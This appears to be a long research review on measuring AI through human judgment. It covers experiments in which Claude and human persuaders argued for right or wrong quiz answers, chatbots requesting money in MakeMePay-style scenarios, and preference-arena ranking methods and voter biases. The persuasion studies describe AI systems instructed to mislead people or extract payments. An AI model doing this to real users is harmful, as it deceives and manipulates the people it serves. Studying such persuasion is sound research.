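Compliance includes answers that people would have given anyway. Since the answer the persuader argued for was drawn at random, a quiz taker who ignored the persuader would still comply about half the time over the whole quiz. Compliance was 17.5 points above that level with Claude and 9.9 points above it with human persuaders. When the persuader argued for the right answer, a quiz taker who ignored the chat would have complied much more often, because people who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude's 88.6% compliance rate in those cases therefore includes many answers that people would have given without being persuaded.

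Comparing accuracy with the control group's gives a better idea of each persuader's effect. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. The human persuaders changed it by 7.8 points in each direction.

Claude seems better at misleading people than at informing them, but accuracy started at 70%, so it could raise the score by at most 30 points and lower it by as much as 70. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same quiz takers without the 12 questions that over 90% of the control group had answered correctly. Claude's benefit rose to 15.3 points and its harm fell to 10.9, so it now seemed better at informing.

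The ceiling doesn't explain why Claude's lead over humans was so small for right answers. Removing the easy questions should have made a hidden lead easier to see, but the lead shrank from 3.5 points to 2.7 and was no longer statistically significant.

### What paying both sides adds

Liu and colleagues paid each participant £5 for about half an hour. They also gave £10 bonuses to the 50 most successful persuaders, the 50 most accurate quiz takers who had a persuader, and the 25 most accurate who worked alone.

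The persuaders' bonus motivated Claude's human opponents, and the quiz takers' bonus meant they could lose money by agreeing out of politeness or to end the conversation sooner. A changed answer is therefore better evidence of a changed belief than it would be without the quiz takers' bonus.

But the experiment can't show how much the quiz takers' bonus mattered, because it had no comparison group without one. The bonus might have made people check the persuader's claims more carefully. It might also have made them rely more on a partner who sounded well informed, which would have raised compliance. To find out, researchers would have to offer the bonus to a random half of the quiz takers.

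The stakes were also low. The 708 quiz takers with a persuader competed for fifty bonuses, worth an average of about 71 pence per person. We can learn little from stakes this small about how people respond to advice on a pension or an operation. People working alone stood to gain about twice as much on average (£1.39), which may have made them try slightly harder. That could have affected the accuracy comparisons between them and the other groups, but not the comparison between Claude and the human persuaders.

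### Experience of the persuader

Claude's lead over the humans shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each further question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. The humans' influence stayed about the same. A one-question quiz would therefore have shown a much larger lead than a ten-question quiz with the same people.

The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Compliance on those fell by about 1.6 points per question, while the smaller fall for right answers could have been chance. Liu and colleagues also found that compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5% after Claude had argued for a wrong answer and the quiz taker had remained at least 80% confident in the right one. After the same experience with human persuaders, compliance hardly changed (60.0% to 59.1%).

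It seems likely that catching Claude out made people trust it less. People who catch a persuader out probably know more than others, and so might comply less anyway, but that should have lowered compliance with the human persuaders too. Claude's style may also have contributed, since its messages contained more repeated rhetorical patterns than the humans' did.

Jones and colleagues tested the effect of experience by randomly assigning people an AI assistant that had been right in all, half or none of their earlier conversations. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an assistant with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference.

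Liu's quiz takers did not learn the answers until the end either, yet they apparently became more wary of Claude, perhaps because they already knew many of the answers and could catch some of its false claims themselves. Jones and colleagues used much harder questions. Students in the first experiment got only 49% right on their own, so they may have noticed too few of the persuader's mistakes to learn from them.

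Experience with an adviser may also affect the comparison between AI and humans. In another experiment with feedback, Jones and colleagues found that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and that a good record helped the AI more than it helped the humans. A test with unfamiliar advisers could therefore underestimate the influence of an assistant someone has relied on for months.

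### A short lesson in how AI works

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people become harder to persuade after learning how language models work. The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to either an exercise of about 15 minutes or an 11-minute video on the history of AI. In the exercise, participants acted as a language model in training, predicting the next word, imitating model answers and choosing between replies to earn a reward. The exercise also covered ways that AI systems persuade people, such as emotional appeals and personalised messages.

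Each participant then talked to a GPT-4o chatbot. It asked for a charity donation, tried to get money without giving a good reason, or recommended hotels while promoting certain ones. After adjusting for participants' background, Fan and colleagues found that the exercise lowered the odds of giving in by 42%. If half of a group would otherwise have given in, about 37% would do so after the exercise.

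The 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 65% lower odds, so the exercise may have had a large effect or almost none. It is also unclear which part of the exercise worked. Participants rated their AI knowledge higher afterwards, but neither those ratings nor their trust in AI explained the drop in persuasion. The warnings about manipulation may have mattered more than the lesson on training, or taking an active part may have made people more alert than watching a video did.

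The exercise seems to have made people warier in general, since persuasion was lower in the charity and hotel scenarios too. Fan and colleagues told participants to treat the money as real, but nobody could lose any.

### When an AI system plays the target

Researchers sometimes replace the person being persuaded with another AI. OpenAI's MakeMePay test, from which Fan and colleagues took their second scenario, has one model play a con artist and another play someone who has just received $100. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4.5 got a payment from GPT-4o in 57% of 1,000 conversations. Among the people who had watched the history video, only 32.4% paid. Fan and colleagues conclude that tests with AI targets may overestimate how easily humans give in.

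The human figure comes from only 34 people, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 49%. A bigger problem is that the persuader also differed, with GPT-4.5 making the requests in OpenAI's test and GPT-4o making them in the human experiment. OpenAI noticed that GPT-4.5 often asked for just $2 or $3, which helped it because any payment counted as a success. A fair comparison would use the same persuader with both human and AI targets.

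### Traits that made little difference

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that people who already know AI well are harder to persuade, even if a short lesson can have that effect. In its preregistered experiment, 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For some proposals, they first chatted with an AI system for three minutes. Some systems had instructions to argue for one side, while others had instructions only to stay on topic.

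On average, the conversations moved people 3.5 percentage points towards the system's side. Nearly all of this shift came from the systems instructed to argue, and the others had no detectable effect. Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether the effect depended on people's trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, interest in politics or range of news sources. None of these made a significant difference once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

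This is good evidence against very large differences, but smaller ones could have been missed. The difference in effect between two halves of a sample has about twice the standard error of the overall effect. The conversations without instructions to argue also had little effect that a trait could strengthen or weaken. In the conversations with such instructions, people more interested in politics were persuaded less, but this result was not statistically significant after correction, and it reversed in the conversations without them. Aldahoul and colleagues treat it as noise.

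The only difference that survived was political. People moved about 6 points less when the system argued against their own party, although the researchers had predicted no such gap. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the AI's lead over humans was larger among people who were initially less favourable to a policy. Differences in how the teams measured opinion may explain part of the conflict. Hackenburg's scale could register a small shift from firm opposition, but Aldahoul's participants could only support or oppose a proposal, so someone who went from strongly against to slightly against would count as unmoved.

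Other traits may matter more than familiarity with AI. Jones and colleagues found that people with a high "need for cognition", a tendency to enjoy thinking hard, resisted persuasion best. Aldahoul's experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether any trait affects the AI's lead over humans.

### The average across studies

The near-zero average difference between AI and human persuaders in the December 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues has a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations. That interval describes the average, and individual studies varied much more. The usual measure of this variation is:

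I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance in the true difference from study to study, and σ² is the typical variance due to chance. In this meta-analysis I² was 76%, so chance accounted for about a quarter of the variation. If the 12 results had roughly equal weight, the true difference in a new study could plausibly lie between about −0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. AI could therefore clearly win in one study and humans in another, even though the average is close to zero.

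We can't tell from the analysis whether differences between the people being persuaded caused any of this variation. Hölbling and colleagues did not test for effects of those people's characteristics, and they had few different populations to compare. All seven studies recruited from online panels (Prolific, Lucid and Mechanical Turk), mostly in the United States. The average could be quite different among people who rarely use the internet or have never taken a paid survey.

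## Preference arenas: who votes and how votes are combined

A preference arena takes votes from whoever visits and lets them choose what to ask, whereas researchers who run a persuasion test decide whom to recruit. The best-known arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* (mid-2026) that it had more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors.

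### From one vote to a rating

The simplest way to turn votes into a ranking would be to use the share of contests that each model won, but that would flatter a model that had mostly faced weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every AI model a rating and predicts each contest from the difference between two ratings. In its usual form, the probability that model i beats model j is:

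P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

Software finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Only differences between ratings matter, so the site anchors the scale by giving one reference model a fixed rating. The site counted a tie as half a win and half a loss (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

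The scale is logarithmic, and each 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten:

| Gap in rating | Win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 50.1% |
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1506 and its Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1505 on a 2026 list of the best text models at each price on Arena. By the formula, Fable would win about 501 of every 1,000 contests against Opus. IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B scored 1306 on the same list, so voters would still prefer it to Fable about a quarter of the time.

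### How one rating can hide two groups

Here is an invented example. Two groups of people vote on models X and Y. Group A prefers X 60% of the time, and group B prefers X only 25% of the time. The ranking depends on how many of the votes come from each group:

| Share of votes from group A | X's win rate | X's lead in rating points | X's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 70 | First |
| 80% | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 25% = 53% | 21 | First |
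| 70% | 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 25% = 49.5% | −3 | Second |
| 0% | 25% | −191 | Second |

The leading model changes when group A casts about 71% of the votes, even if no voter changes their mind and neither model improves.

Group A moderately prefers X, and group B strongly prefers Y. When group A casts 70% of the votes, the combined result is a 3-point gap, which makes it look as if people hardly care which model they get. A single rating for each model cannot show that the groups disagree.

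Collecting more votes shows more precisely how X does with this mix of voters, but someone in group A would still be better off with X. The margin of error on the 49.5% is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 votes and about 0.1 with a million.

A group's share of the votes can also differ from its share of the people. Arena's *FAQ* invites visitors to vote as often as they like. Suppose 80% of visitors belong to group A and the rest, in group B, vote twice as often. Group A then casts two-thirds of the votes, and X drops to second place with 48%.

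### Who votes at Arena

Arena's voters choose to take part. Arena describes them as a "diverse global community" that includes AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but this description doesn't include how many votes come from each group. The voting data Arena shares with researchers cover the prompts, the outcomes and the pairs of models, which is not enough to calculate model ratings by voters' age or occupation.

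Angelopoulos compares voting on the site to democracy, because it is how Arena can "represent people". The comparison is a bit generous because Arena, unlike an election, has no defined electorate and does not limit each person to one vote.

The pool of voters is also changing quickly. Arena had more than 5 million monthly users in January 2026, about half the mid-2026 figure if the two counts are comparable. A model's rating could change because new voters want different things from AI or because regular voters' standards change.

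Changes to the site can have a similar effect. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment that turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models. Arena began counting votes from these contests in May 2026. Their prompts are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added the earlier votes.

### What voters know, ask and like

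New voters can change a ranking because they know more, ask different questions or have different tastes. In an ordinary arena all three change together, so researchers need special comparisons to separate their effects. Chiang and colleagues tested the effect of knowledge by having student experts judge the same answers as the arena's voters. They tested the effect of questions by using the same AI judge across topics.

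People's occupations seem to affect both what they ask and which models they prefer. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied more than 100,000 contests on an arena run by the data company Scale AI. People in science and technology mainly wanted help with solving problems, while legal professionals often wanted drafts. Gu and colleagues report that profession influenced which models people preferred, and that topic alone did not account for the differences. Arena also offers occupational rankings, but it sorts votes by prompt, not by the voter's occupation, so a question about contracts could come from a solicitor or a tenant.

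Taste is harder to study because voters don't have to explain their choices. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o to suggest reasons for 18,319 early Chatbot Arena votes. Each vote could have several reasons. The suggested reasons included clarity for 48% of votes, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29% and conciseness for 15%. They then ranked the models separately for each reason. GPT-4 ranked first overall but third on conciseness, where the older GPT-3.5 came first. Google's PaLM 2 ranked sixth overall and fourteenth on conciseness.

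An arena whose voters like short answers might therefore have ranked GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. But the conciseness ranking probably exaggerates the effect, because it uses only votes that conciseness seemed to decide. People who like short answers also care about other things, and would presumably reject a short answer that was wrong.

A confident tone can win votes too. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) cites research by Tom Hosking and colleagues, who found that assertive answers bias human ratings and that raters give too little weight to factual errors. Voters who can check the facts should be less prone to both biases, so knowledge and taste are not entirely separate.

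### Rankings by age, politics and ethnicity

Petrova and colleagues at the recruitment site Prolific built an arena called HUMAINE to find out how much rankings differ between groups. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and paid them £9 an hour to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then picked a winner or declared a tie.

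HUMAINE's statistical model adds group preferences to Bradley–Terry. The advantage of model i over model j for a particular voter is:

(θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/√3

Here θ is a model's general rating. The u term is the sum of its adjustments for the voter's age group, ethnicity and politics, and the √3 keeps three adjustments from counting for more than one would. In the invented example, this method could give X different ratings for groups A and B. For the overall ranking, Petrova and colleagues weighted the groups by their shares in census data.

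| Characteristic | Average difference between a model's rank in one group and its overall rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and among older people in both countries. An arena whose voters were mostly young Americans could therefore have had a different winner.

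Some of this movement must be noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and small differences in votes could move them several places. But noise should affect all three characteristics, so it probably doesn't explain why the shift for age was about twice as large as the shifts for the other two.

Participants picked their own topics, so young and old people may have asked about different things. The age result therefore doesn't show that they want different things from the same answer. To test taste alone, Petrova and colleagues would have to show both age groups the same conversations.

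HUMAINE also asked voters to compare the models on specific qualities. For trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the verdicts were ties, compared with 10% for the overall winner. Ordinary conversations seem to give voters little evidence about a model's safety, so a high arena rank is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Researchers as voters

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena for questions about scientific literature, such as the current challenges in studying large RNA molecules. The site finds relevant papers for each question and gives them to two AI models, which write answers with citations. The first phase used 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Zhao and colleagues collected 20,832 votes.

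To check the votes, a second researcher from a similar field judged 400 of the same pairs and agreed with the first 82% of the time. Researchers who rejudged their own pairs at least two weeks later gave the same verdict 94% of the time. Most disagreement therefore came from differences between people, even among specialists in closely related fields.

Rankings varied by discipline. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rating overall and in both natural science and engineering, but Claude Opus 4.1 led in the humanities and social sciences, and Gemini 3 Pro led in healthcare. GPT-5.1 ranked second in natural science and eighteenth in the humanities and social sciences, but it had only 200 contests across all four disciplines, so much of that difference could be chance. Voters in each discipline also judged different questions, so the variation in rankings may not be due to the voters alone.

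SciArena offers a fairly direct comparison with general arenas. Zhao and colleagues added features such as length to the Bradley–Terry model and estimated how strongly each one influenced votes. They compared the results with published figures for Search Arena, where the public compares AI systems that search the web:

| Feature of the answer | Effect on SciArena votes | Effect on Search Arena votes |
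|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.141 | 0.33 |
| More citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Citations that don't support the claim | −0.154 | 0.27 |

A positive number means that the feature attracts votes. The figure for length in Chatbot Arena was 0.25. If two models are otherwise equal, an effect of 0.33 gives the one with a one-unit advantage about 58% of the votes, while 0.141 gives it 53.5%. (This assumes that the platforms measured length in the same units.)

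The researchers were less impressed by length, but their expertise may not be the reason. Zhao and colleagues had the models write plain text and used another AI model to standardize the format, so long answers couldn't gain from headings and bullet points. The questions and AI models also differed between the sites.

The result for citations is more convincing. Search Arena's voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as useful ones, while SciArena's voters penalised them. Formatting doesn't obviously explain this difference. Researchers are more likely to notice when a citation has nothing to do with the claim, though SciArena's training session may have encouraged its voters to check.

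### Votes that cost nothing

An Arena voter loses nothing by clicking at random. If a share c of the votes is random and careful voters prefer a model with probability p, its win rate becomes:

(1 − c)p + c/2

If 10% of votes are random, a model that would otherwise win 60% of its contests against another wins 59%, and its lead shrinks from 70 rating points to 63. Random votes spread evenly over all contests narrow the gaps between models without favouring any of them, but models with similar ratings can swap places by chance. In a case study by Huang and colleagues, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

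Even an interested community makes some mistakes. When SciArena opened to other researchers, team members reviewed a sample of the new votes. Of the 133 they felt able to judge, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong.

Some voters may also favour a particular model. Arena doesn't count votes cast when the voter knows the models' names, but Huang and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can accurately identify which model wrote an answer. They also cite research in which a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million significantly changed the top rankings.

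Two milder biases appeared when Arena turned ordinary chats into contests. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The second bias could be loyalty, or the new answer may have fitted the conversation better. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them from the ratings.

### Choosing the variant that voters like

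Developers have much more to gain from a high ranking than voters do. A developer could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The paper's main contributors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

The highest of several scores can be too high through luck alone. The Cohere team submitted two identical copies of one of its models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, large enough that the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above the copies' true score.

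LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes how much this matters. It notes that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and calculates that luck would add only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, an advantage that would fade as new votes came in. LMArena attributes the roughly 100-point gain in the Cohere team's simulation to an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It also rejects the claim of special treatment, saying that any developer may test as many variants as the site can handle.

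Fresh votes remove luck, as LMArena says, but they don't remove an advantage that comes from matching the voters' tastes. If one variant gives longer, warmer answers and Arena's voters like them, it will keep its high score. LMArena regards this as a benefit because the site helps developers find their best model. But the variant is known to be best only for the people who vote there. A hospital choosing a model for its doctors might have preferred one of the other 26 variants.

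Developers can also train on the site's data. The Cohere team raised the share of arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, which increased its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. The experiment shows that training on arena data can help a model win more often with an AI judge on arena-style questions, but it doesn't show how many rating points the model would gain from human votes.

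Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which sets out the rules in force since April 2026, still allows developers to test several unreleased variants anonymously and receive conversation data from the tests. Arena needs at least 1,000 votes to list a model, and it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These rules address scores that are high by chance, but developers can still tune their models to Arena's voters.

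### Two votes that changed first place

Huang and colleagues examined how few votes could decide a ranking. They looked for the votes whose removal would do most to reverse the order of two models, removed them and recalculated the ratings.

| Platform | Judges | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Site visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
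| Search Arena | Site visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one preview version of GPT-4 ahead of another. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect under Bradley–Terry because a loss pulls on a model's rating in proportion to how likely the model was to win. A loss by a 95% favourite therefore counts almost twice as much as a loss in an even contest.

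The two votes were the most damaging that Huang and colleagues could find, and removing two at random would almost never change the winner. The result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, though ranking them first and second suggests a clearer difference. With a close result like this, more votes could show which model is better on average, if either is, but they would not resolve the disagreement between groups A and B.

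Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking was more robust because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. The experts may have helped a little, but the ranking was also fairly robust with an AI judge. The 80 fixed questions probably mattered more, as did comparing only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely.

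## How voters' standards change over time

Voters can also change their standards. In early 2023, few people had used more than one capable chatbot, but by the summer of 2024 many Arena visitors had tried several. They might have begun to reject answers they would once have accepted. Similarly, readers used to GPT-4's answers still looked for long ones when they judged GPT-5.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu use Arena's public voting records to test whether voters' standards change over time. Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse, and sometimes the company really has changed it. To rule that out, the researchers kept only votes on pairs of unchanged models, meaning dated versions that companies promise not to update, such as gpt-4-0314, and models with published weights. They left out names like claude-1, which can point to a newer model.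 That left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs, from May 2023 to August 2024.

### Two questions in one vote

Arena voters use three of the four buttons to judge which answer is better, and the fourth, "both are bad", to say that neither is good enough. Chen and colleagues describe the vote using the quality the voter sees in each answer (q_a and q_b) and the voter's threshold r, the lowest quality the voter will accept.

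- If max(q_a, q_b) < r, the voter rejects both answers.
- Otherwise, the voter picks the answer with the higher quality.

(This leaves out ties, which made up 19% of the votes.)

When voters raise their threshold for an acceptable answer, wins can turn into "both are bad" votes even if no one changes their mind about which answer is better. Suppose a voter thinks one answer deserves 6 out of 10 and the other 5. With a threshold of 4, the voter picks the first answer. With a threshold of 7, the voter rejects both. "Both are bad" is an *absolute verdict* because it compares the answers with the voter's own standard, while choosing between them is a *relative verdict* because it compares them only with each other.

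Rising standards can still affect the win rate indirectly, because votes that reject both answers are left out of the count. For example, if the stronger model wins 60% of 50 votes on easy questions and 80% of 50 votes on hard ones, it wins 70% overall. If voters start rejecting both answers to half of the hard questions, 75 votes still have a winner, and the stronger model wins 50 of them, or 67%. So relative verdicts can stay stable as standards rise, but this isn't guaranteed.

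### Harsher verdicts on the same models

Chen and colleagues compared votes on each pair of models only with earlier or later votes on the same pair, so a trend could not arise just because better models joined the site and changed which models people saw.

| Outcome | Average | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
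| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of wins | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Fourteen model pairs received at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. Between the two periods, the share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, and the overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

The direction of the change is clearer than its size. Most of the votes (92%) were cast in 2024, and a typical vote concerned a pair that stayed on the site for about two months. The 1.71 figure therefore comes mostly from many short, overlapping comparisons. In month-by-month estimates, rejections were 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, a rise of about 1.2 points a month. For the few pairs that lasted at least six months, the rise was 1.1 points a month.

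Voters' relative verdicts were stable over seven and a half months in 2024. The stronger model's share of wins could have changed by at most about 2 points in either direction (95% confidence interval), while rejections rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its May level before partly recovering, but this result comes from few votes on a small set of early models.

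Higher standards can also shrink the gaps between models' ratings without changing their order. Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model when they calculate ratings. Suppose the stronger model always wins two-thirds of the contests that have a winner. If 64% of contests have a winner, its overall score is 0.64 × 2/3 + 0.36 × 1/2, or 61%, which corresponds to a lead of about 75 rating points. If higher standards reduce the share of contests with a winner to 50%, its score falls to 58% and its lead to about 58 points. The smaller lead might be mistaken for a slight improvement in the weaker model.

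### The same voters and the newcomers

The same trend could have appeared without anyone's standards rising, if enthusiasts voted first and sceptics came later. Chen and colleagues therefore followed individual voters. Among the 24,508 they could observe for at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. They also compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair of models more than a month apart, and found a rise of 2.30 points a month. That comparison had only 11,642 votes, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 to 3.6.

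Voters who arrived a month later were also 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject the same pair on their first recorded vote. They had no earlier votes on record in Arena, so they seem to have developed their higher standards elsewhere, perhaps by using other chatbots.

Both tests are imperfect because they identify voters by network address, which Arena has scrambled for privacy. An office or a university can look like a single voter, so if different people there start voting, that voter's standards may seem to change. A regular voter who moves to a new network looks like a newcomer. Later newcomers may also have been different kinds of people from earlier ones. But the two tests have different weaknesses, so it is fairly unlikely that both would produce a false trend of similar size.

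### Could something else explain it?

The most obvious alternative explanation for the trend is that questions got harder over time. Arena's log includes each prompt's language and labels for features such as difficulty, maths and code. Adjusting for these lowered the trend only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. For easy English questions with a single exchange, the trend was 1.30 points a month.

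However, the log does not include the text of the prompts, and two requests with the same labels can differ greatly in difficulty. As the closest available substitute for repeated questions, Chen and colleagues used a group of prompts that many visitors had submitted. The trend there was 1.61, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They also calculated how much the unrecorded features of prompts would have to matter to account for the whole trend. If those features had shifted in step with the recorded ones, recorded and unrecorded features together would have to explain about 23% of the variation in votes. The recorded features explain 2%. Harder questions could well be responsible for part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

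Companies can also change how they run a model without changing the model itself, for example by adding hidden instructions or limiting answer length. Only eight of the 40 models the researchers checked gave answers of steady length throughout. For pairs of these models, the trend was 1.16 points a month, about a third below the main estimate. This may mean that changes in how companies ran the other models made some answers worse, although the steady models also covered a different mix of months.

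Arena's programmers changed the voting page 56 times during the period. When Chen and colleagues measured only the trends between consecutive changes, rejections still rose by 1.03 points a month. When they divided the period only at the eleven largest changes, the rise was 2.61 points a month. Changes to the interface therefore don't seem to explain the rise, but these results are another reason to treat the 1.71 figure as approximate.

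The last alternative explanation is that a good answer makes the next one look worse. Arena chooses which models a visitor sees, so the researchers could test this, and they found that people were no harsher just after seeing a strong model. An extra 100 rating points for the better model in the previous contest changed the chance of a rejection by −0.11 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. If better models did raise people's standards, they seem to have done so gradually.

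The records can't show that better models were the cause. The average rating of the models on Arena rose in almost a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit the records equally well. The records also can't show whether voters came to demand more or became better at spotting mistakes. An experiment could settle much of this by giving some people stronger AI systems to use for a while and others weaker ones, then asking both groups to rate the same saved answers.

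### The same problem with synthetic voices

Researchers who study computer-generated speech ran into this difficulty years earlier. They usually ask listeners to rate each voice from 1 to 5, then report the average. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate voices from a 2013 competition alongside modern ones. The old voices scored one point lower than they had in 2013.

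Rankings were much more stable than scores. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, combined 187 systems from several years of competitions in one new test. Within each competition, the correlation between the old and new scores was at least 0.91, although in some competitions the scores typically moved by more than three-quarters of a point. The order of the systems stayed largely the same even though the new listeners were native speakers of Japanese rating English speech.

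The speech results don't show that listeners' standards rose over the years, because ratings also depend on the other voices in the test. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) reports that when a test includes only good systems, the lowest-ranked of them tend to lose the most compared with their ratings in a broader test. Listeners seem to spread their ratings over whatever range of quality they hear, so an old voice could score a point lower against better voices even if both tests took place on the same afternoon. This is consistent with Arena's finding that one strong opponent makes no difference, because listeners in these speech tests hear many voices in one sitting.

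### What happened after August 2024

Chen and colleagues used Arena records that are now more than two years old. Over the period those records cover, the site's models improved enough that one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Voters still rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6% of all contests) as at the beginning (19.4%), which suggests that their standards rose as the models improved.

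That balance doesn't seem to have lasted. In AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), a talk by Arena's Peter Gostev, the share of "both are bad" votes in contests between top-25 models fell from 17–20% before reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) to about 9% in early 2026. For difficult software questions, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

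Either the models began to improve faster than people's standards rose, or standards stopped rising. We can't tell which from Gostev's figures, because the models in the top 25 kept changing. Gostev also says people's questions and expectations have shifted since the early days. If standards kept rising, the fall from 17–20% to 9% understates how much better the answers became.

### Re-judging fixed models

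A platform can correct for changing standards by keeping some old models in use and having people judge them again in each period. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 unchanged models, each with at least 10,000 votes. For each model, they took these steps:

1. Set aside every contest involving that model.
2. Use the remaining pairs of unchanged models to estimate how far rejections had risen by each month.
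3. Subtract that rise from the rejections in the model's own contests.
4. Measure whatever trend is left.

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, with rejections rising by an average of 1.40 points a month. Afterwards, the average rise was 0.19 points.

This is good evidence that the 17 models did not decline for separate reasons. It is weaker evidence that the voters were responsible, because harder questions would also have affected all the models together, and the correction would have removed that effect too. Removing both effects is an advantage for anyone who only wants to track a product fairly. A stricter version would keep the old questions and answers as well as the old models, so that only the judges could change.

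The same method works for approval ratings. Suppose the share of users who reject a company's chatbot rises from 12% one year to 16% the next, while rejections of a fixed set of reference answers rise from 20% to 26%. The chatbot's corrected figure for the second year is 16 − 6 = 10%, so it has improved. The subtraction assumes that a change in standards affects every system by the same number of points. This was roughly true on Arena, where the trend was 1.63 for the weakest third of pairs and 1.75 for the strongest. The assumption would fail for a system so good that hardly anyone rejects it.

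Speech researchers have used old systems as references since at least 2009. In *The Blizzard Challenge 2009*, King and Karaiskos (2009) included three systems from earlier years. They suggested that a new system's rank relative to these might be comparable from year to year, but advised against comparing the scores themselves. By contrast, the Mixtral model that anchors the ratings in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixes the scale for relative verdicts, but not how good an answer must be before people accept it.

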